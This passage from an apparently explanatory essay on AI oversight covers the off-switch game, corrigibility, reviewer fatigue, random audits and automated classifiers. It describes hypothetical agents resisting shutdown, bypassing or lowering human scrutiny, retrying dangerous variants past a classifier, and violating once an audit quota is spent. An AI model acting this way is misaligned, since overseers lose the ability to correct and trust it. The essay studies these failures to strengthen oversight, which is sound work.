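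*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bookings Alice would have disliked.

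The assistant's incentive to ask depends on Alice's decision being linked to what the booking is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot has no incentive to defer to a human whose decisions it treats as random. If Alice approved 60% of proposals regardless of their value, asking would be worth 0.6 · 10 = 6, and the assistant would do better to book without asking. A naive agent need not make this mistake, because it can treat Alice's rule as fixed and still know that the rule favours good bookings.

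The off-switch game lasts for one decision and also treats the human's rule as fixed, so it does not cover fatigue. An invented extension shows what changes when the agent knows how it affects the overseer. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right. Asking about the hotel is then worth 18 − 26ε. The assistant could also ask 20 trivial questions, each worth 0.05, but answering them would tire Alice enough to raise ε from 0 to 0.1. The assistant would gain 1 from the trivial questions and lose 2.6 on the hotel, so it does not ask them. The coding agent that asked permission to list a directory had no such reason to avoid asking.

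By the same calculation, the assistant stops asking once ε exceeds about 0.31, because asking is then worth less than 10. Its objective therefore gives it a reason to keep Alice alert, but also a reason to bypass her if she is already exhausted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for this trade-off when the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking over the best alternative is

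σ² · (average slope of the approval probability as U rises) − |μ| · (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

A reviewer who approves everything has a slope of zero and never overrules a robot that expects its action to be good. Asking then has no advantage, so even a small delay would lead the robot to act alone. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive to ask, but designers cannot simply make the robot very uncertain about everything, because in the paper's simulations a robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted produced less value for its user. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

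### Objections to the off-switch argument

The argument assumes that the agent wants what the human wants, is uncertain what that is, and has an accurate model of how the human decides. Neth shows that a small amount of error can break the result. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking immediately is worth 40, and asking Alice is worth 40.5 if she is perfectly reliable. If the assistant expects more than about 1.2% of her answers to be wrong, it books without asking.

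Neth also points out that deferring differs from learning. At an error rate of 2%, an assistant free to ignore Alice's answer would book even after a refusal. It would put the chance that the refusal was a mistake at only about 16%, but it would still book because a booking she likes gains 45 on average, while one she dislikes loses only 5. Ignoring the refusal may be sensible if the assistant's initial beliefs are sound. But researchers proposed the off-switch game because they doubted that designers could specify human preferences correctly, and getting the initial beliefs about those preferences right may be just as hard.

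Errors in the agent's model of human values can do more damage. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. A risky course of action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, but the faulty robot thinks it is worth either 2 or 54. It has no reason to obey an order to stop, since it expects to benefit the human either way. In 5% of cases it causes the loss of 50, which outweighs everything the human could gain in the other cases. If the robot has to obey a shutdown order whatever it believes, the human can give orders that earn 0.9 on average. That protection fails if the robot finds a course of action that prevents anyone from giving it the order.

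The robot can also misread a person who is trying to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps someone build one of two block shapes. The next block must go at the side for the shape the person wants, but could go at the side or on top for the other shape. The robot assumes that the person is building as if alone, without trying to tell it anything. If it initially assigns probability b to the right shape, seeing a block placed at the side raises this only to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, the result is below one half, so the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the person does.

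A robot that expects the person to choose informative moves avoids this failure. It reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have placed the block on top, so it can infer the goal from a block placed at the side. The robot that fails ignores the person's response to it, much as a naive agent does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that their method solves a class of games in which one move can reveal the goal, and they tested it on the block-building task. Assistance games generally take too much computation to solve exactly.

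The case for deference is also weaker when the agent and its overseer know different things. For example, if an agent knows that a folder is a duplicate and its reviewer does not, the agent may regard the reviewer's refusal to delete it as a mistake. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should, but the proof's conditions include that the agent knows everything the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

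An assistant that shares the human's goals may still have reason to interfere with what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds three reasons: to pass on private information, to test what the human prefers, and to prevent a poor decision by an irrational human. The reason to test preferences disappears if the human plays optimally or can communicate preferences directly. So an agent that values the overseer's judgement as information does not always have a reason to leave the overseer's evidence alone.

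Finally, the human is the only source of information in the original game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the agent gets its information as well as how accurate its beliefs are. A coding agent can read documentation, run tests and study other users' feedback, so its reviewer is rarely its only source.

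### Limiting influence without profiting from it

An agent could also use the informed agent's knowledge to predict its effect on oversight and keep that effect within a limit, while leaving the effect out of its objective. In the small model, it would calculate its payoff as if scrutiny stayed at 1, and use the true response function only to check that scrutiny stays between 0.8 and 1.2. With k = −0.4, it would choose a boldness of 0.5, which leaves scrutiny at 0.8. With k = 0.5, it would choose 0.4 and earn 0.24, almost as much as the informed agent.

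A fixed penalty would not work as well as a limit. If the informed agent received a penalty of 1 for each unit by which scrutiny fell, it would still choose a boldness of 2.5 when k = −0.4, because the gain would exceed the penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach to shutdown. It proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for an agent that accepts correction, across problems where the agent can rewrite its reward or shut down. The paper proposes separate safety objectives that rank above the task, so that no amount of task success can compensate for violating them.

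Even when there is a limit, it still matters to remove the agent's gain from lower scrutiny, because the agent's model may be wrong. Suppose the agent believes that k is −0.1 when it is really −0.4, so it thinks any boldness up to 2 is within the limit. An agent that gains nothing from lower scrutiny chooses a boldness of 1, where scrutiny is 0.6. An agent that counts the gain chooses 1.25, where scrutiny is 0.5. Both break the limit, but the second breaks it by more.

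To build such an agent, designers would have to decide what to limit. Scrutiny alone is a poor choice, since a reviewer can also raise it by rejecting sound work. It would be better to use the rates at which the reviewer catches dangerous requests and rejects safe ones, but to measure those rates, designers need requests they already know to be dangerous or safe.

The limit also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of doing nothing, and acknowledge that this is hard to define in practice. For example, a reviewer whose agent did nothing would be well rested but would have nothing to review, and might lose the skill. Any baseline has to stay the same across releases. Otherwise, if each release could lower scrutiny by a tenth of its latest level, ten releases could reduce it to about 35% of its original level.

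Limiting every change an agent causes in its reviewer would also rule out desirable influence. For example, an agent that warns its reviewer about an unusually dangerous command should be able to make the reviewer more careful. Designers could borrow the idea behind ParetoUD and allow influence that the reviewer would endorse both before and after it occurs, but this doesn't settle the hard cases, where the reviewer would endorse it at only one of those times.

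Researchers have tested only parts of this design. In the simulated recommender of Farquhar and colleagues, removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the change without stopping it, and the objective did not limit the change that remained. Carroll and colleagues analysed their constrained objectives only in toy problems, where they assumed the designer knew exactly how people's preferences change. In earlier work on recommenders (2022), they estimated the shifts a system causes and penalised them. None of these experiments included people overseeing an agent, so they do not show whether an agent could predict a reviewer's fatigue well enough to stay within a limit.

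## Making oversight less open to the agent's influence

Companies can also change the oversight instead of the agent, so that the naive agent's assumption comes closer to being true. An overseer's decisions should still depend on what the agent does, but less on fatigue, habit or the wording of a request.

### Review rules fixed in advance

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give an economic argument for deciding by rule. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain. If people build there, its best response is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. The government makes the best choice available at each point, yet ends up worse off than if it had banned construction at the start.

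The problem arises because people's decisions today depend on the policy they expect tomorrow, not because governments are short-sighted. By tomorrow those decisions have already been made, so a government that chooses its policy afresh ignores how the expected policy affected them. Choosing afresh is best only if expected policy doesn't affect earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect the government's goals. Kydland and Prescott therefore want governments to compare policy rules by their results and keep to a good one.

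An overseer reviewing an agent's work is in the same position as the government. Suppose an agent sometimes starts reorganising a database without permission. Letting it finish takes 4 hours of the team's time overall, while stopping it halfway takes 10. A reviewer who decides case by case will let it finish, and if training rewards the agent for finished jobs, it will start more of them. Always stopping such jobs takes more time per job, but the agent then gains nothing by starting one. This rule saves the team time if it reduces the number of these jobs by more than 60%.

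Suppose the company in the small model uses software to fix scrutiny at 1. Then k is zero and the overseer's rule meets the super exogeneity condition, so naive and informed agents both choose a boldness of 1. With the complacent overseer, they chose 5/3 and 5/2 respectively. A rule can also respond to the agent's conduct, provided the company settles the response in advance. If scrutiny is 1 + 2a, an informed agent chooses a boldness of only 0.2. A naive agent retrained against this rule alternates between 0 and 1, so a rule this strict works better if the agent can take the rule into account when it plans.

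A rule works as a commitment only if it changes more slowly than the agent adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a classifier and the people it classifies when each side keeps adjusting to the other. The slower side leads, because the faster side adapts fully to each change and the slower side can plan for that. For example, spammers who change their emails once a week do best to plan for how a filter that retrains every few hours will respond. By analogy, an overseer who adjusts to every release of the agent lets the agent lead. But in some common learning problems, both sides do better when the classifier follows.

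Claude Code's auto mode has rules of this kind. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But fixed rules miss what their designers did not foresee, such as a dangerous script with an ordinary name, and they sometimes block good work. A company also can only commit to things like which requests need a second reviewer, not to a tired reviewer reading carefully.

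### Random audits

Random audits can catch problems that no rule anticipated. If chance decides which requests get a full check, the agent can't avoid a check by wording a request well or sending it late in the day. The wording may still affect the auditor's verdict, so auditors need enough time to find out what the action did.

Audits work less well if the agent can tell when they have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods, where the other party sees each inspection. Suppose there is one inspection for two days, and a violation gains 1 if undetected and loses 1 if caught. The inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/3. A violation that day then earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting earns the same, because there is a 1/3 chance that the inspection is used on the first day, which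 makes a violation on the second day safe. If the inspector commits to this plan, the other party complies while an inspection remains, but violates once it is gone.

An inspector who could sometimes inspect on both days would do better to decide separately each day, with a probability just above one half. This uses about one inspection on average and makes a violation unprofitable on either day. A company should likewise decide separately whether to audit each request, rather than use up a quota that the agent can count. The penalty also has to be large enough for the audit rate. If the company audits 2% of requests, the penalty for a detected violation must be at least 49 times the agent's gain from an undetected one.

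Randomly selected checks can still be inaccurate. The US tax authority audits random samples of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, adjusting for what examiners missed raises the estimate for individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The company also needs to commit to continuing random audits. Once an agent seems well behaved, audits rarely find anything but still take up reviewers' time, so the company will be tempted to stop them.

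### Estimating k from randomised sessions

Randomness can also show how an overseer responds. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when records can reveal the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. If a fixed formula computes each prediction from a person's characteristics, then in general no amount of data can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the characteristics. Random variation in the predictions can separate them if someone records the predictions. Similarly, if an agent always sends more requests on harder projects, its logs may not be enough to separate the effect of the requests from the effect of the projects' difficulty.

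Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave open the case where a prediction about one person affects others. A similar problem can arise in oversight, because each request may tire the reviewer before the next. The company should therefore randomise whole sessions rather than individual requests.

Suppose software decides at random, before each session, whether the reviewer will receive 10 requests or 60. The last request is always a planted dangerous command, which does nothing if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers catch 15% of these commands in the short sessions and 9% in the long ones. To put this in the terms of the small model, count 50 extra requests as one unit of boldness, and measure scrutiny as the catch rate divided by its value in short sessions. Scrutiny falls from 1 to 0.6, so

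k = (0.6 − 1) / 1 = −0.4.

If chance did not decide the length, careless reviewers might be overrepresented in the long sessions, as they may have been in Anthropic's experiment.

With catch rates of 15% and 9%, the company would need about 230 sessions of each length for the difference to be twice its standard error. It should also count abandoned sessions, since careless reviewers might quit the long ones more often. The experiment measures only the response to volume within a session. To measure trust that builds over months, or the response to riskier work, the company would have to give randomly chosen teams a bolder agent and wait.

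### A simulated reviewer who tires

If requests do tire reviewers, sending them every risky action may be a mistake. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a guard, a program that either lets a coding agent's action run or escalates it to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, many of them deliberately hard to judge. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. The guard scores each action for risk, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and escalates every action whose score reaches a threshold.

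The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

| Capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
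|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates too many actions, safe requests use up the attention that the reviewer needs for later dangerous ones. But if it escalates too few, it lets dangerous actions run without review, and even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of them. The safest rate is therefore far above the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the guard is safest when it escalates 80 actions.

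Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and chose the rate of decline, the floor of 20% and the perfect start. Turan acknowledges that the advantage of escalating less follows directly from the assumed decline. The labels are also one person's judgement. When a language model labelled the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time.

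The decline needs measuring because the evidence from medicine conflicts. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that readers' performance mostly improved with time on task. It suggests this is partly because radiologists want to reduce illness and can look at an image for as long as they need. A developer can also take their time over a permission prompt, but usually wants to get back to work.

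### Limits, rotation and breaks

In Turan's simulation, raising capacity from 25 to 50 helps slightly more than choosing the safest escalation rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies set a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. It should not approve the excess automatically, because that would give the agent a period without review.

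Companies can also send people fewer requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a proposal by Microsoft to escalate only actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. This requires software that can identify these actions, and Turan's guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too. Fewer prompts may not help if each is still uninformative. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 damage reports involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Yan's rule-writers saw fewer prompts but approved more of the overreaching ones.

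Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI, which could also preserve skills. They based these proposals on research into other kinds of work and did not test them on people overseeing agents. Turan's formula gives an idea of the possible benefit. If the guard escalates all 125 actions and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among them, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 52% of the dangerous actions, two sharing the work would miss 23%, and five would miss none.

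Real reviewers would gain less from rotation, because they make mistakes even when rested. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and rotation cannot raise the catch rate above what a fresh reviewer achieves. A new reviewer also has to learn what the agent has been doing. Very frequent rotation could lower performance if people need time to settle into the work, as the simulated reviewers do in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026).

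Software could instead decide when to rely on a person. Mou and colleagues trained a system to choose between its own answer and a person's according to how reliable that person was likely to be at the time. They tested it on recorded answers from three people who had labelled images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that didn't account for changes over time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Such a system learns how well a person is doing only from the cases it sends them. If it sends a tired reviewer almost nothing, it can't detect when they have recovered, so it has to keep sending some cases.

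### Automated first review

An automated reviewer can check every action, and the catch rate of auto mode's classifier did not change with session length. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in users or tasks may explain part of the gap. Auto mode also ignores users' standing rules if they are broad enough to let any code run, so users who approved such a rule out of habit do not switch off review.

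Even with a flat catch rate for single actions, an agent can still influence the result by retrying. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code looks for another way to proceed. The alternative is usually safer, but suppose an agent tried equally dangerous variants and the classifier caught each with an independent probability of 89%. The chance that at least one of three attempts got through would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. Returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row limits such retries.

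Automated review can also make human reviewers less careful. If 2% of an agent's requests are dangerous and software removes 89% of those, only about 0.2% of the requests that reach a person are dangerous. The calculating reviewer described earlier stopped reading when the rate fell below 1%. If the automated reviewer is itself a language model, Reid and colleagues warn that it may make the same mistakes as the agent or agree with it too readily.

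Training the agent on the automated reviewer's verdicts makes oversight open to the agent's influence again. Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous requests and the reviewer blocks 89. The developers then penalise blocked requests until the agent makes 90% fewer of that kind. About 9 of them remain, along with the 11 that the reviewer misses. As many dangerous requests get through as before, although the 90% fall in blocks looks like a great improvement. The reviewer now catches only 45% of dangerous requests, down from 89%. If the undetected requests also earn rewards, training may make them more common. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the scores of safety monitors out of the agent's training.

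### Measuring drift

Reid et al. and Mitchell et al. suggest many ways to monitor human oversight. The table lists the measurements most likely to show that oversight is changing with the agent, and other possible causes of each change.

| Measurement | Possible sign of drift | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted dangerous requests | Falls after a release | The planted requests became harder |
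| Rejection rate on planted safe requests | Rises | Managers asked reviewers to be stricter |
| Time spent on each review | Falls, or no longer rises with complexity | Reviewers have better tools |
| Rate at which reviewers overrule the agent | Falls | The agent improved, which audits can check |
| Questions from reviewers about high-stakes requests | Become rarer | Prompts contain more information |
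| Share of actions that no person or program reviews | Grows | More of the work is routine |
| Requests per reviewer and age of the queue | Rise | The company has fewer reviewers |
| Style of the agent's reports | Becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | Developers asked for shorter reports |

Planted requests are the most direct of these measurements, but they should be rare. Frequent ones may make reviewers unusually alert, as frequent threats may have done in Wauters's browser game. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers plenty of time to judge past cases, then comparing the results with what they catch under a normal workload. A large gap would suggest that workload is the problem, while poor results in both conditions would suggest that reviewers lack skill or information.

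To find out whether the agent is responsible, the company can keep some randomly chosen teams on the previous version. If the catch rate falls only among teams with the new version, that version is probably the cause. If it falls equally in both groups, the cause may be something else, or both versions may be wearing reviewers down.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff. Evaluating staff this way could also make the measurements unreliable, because reviewers whose pay depended on catching planted requests might learn to recognise those and miss the real ones.
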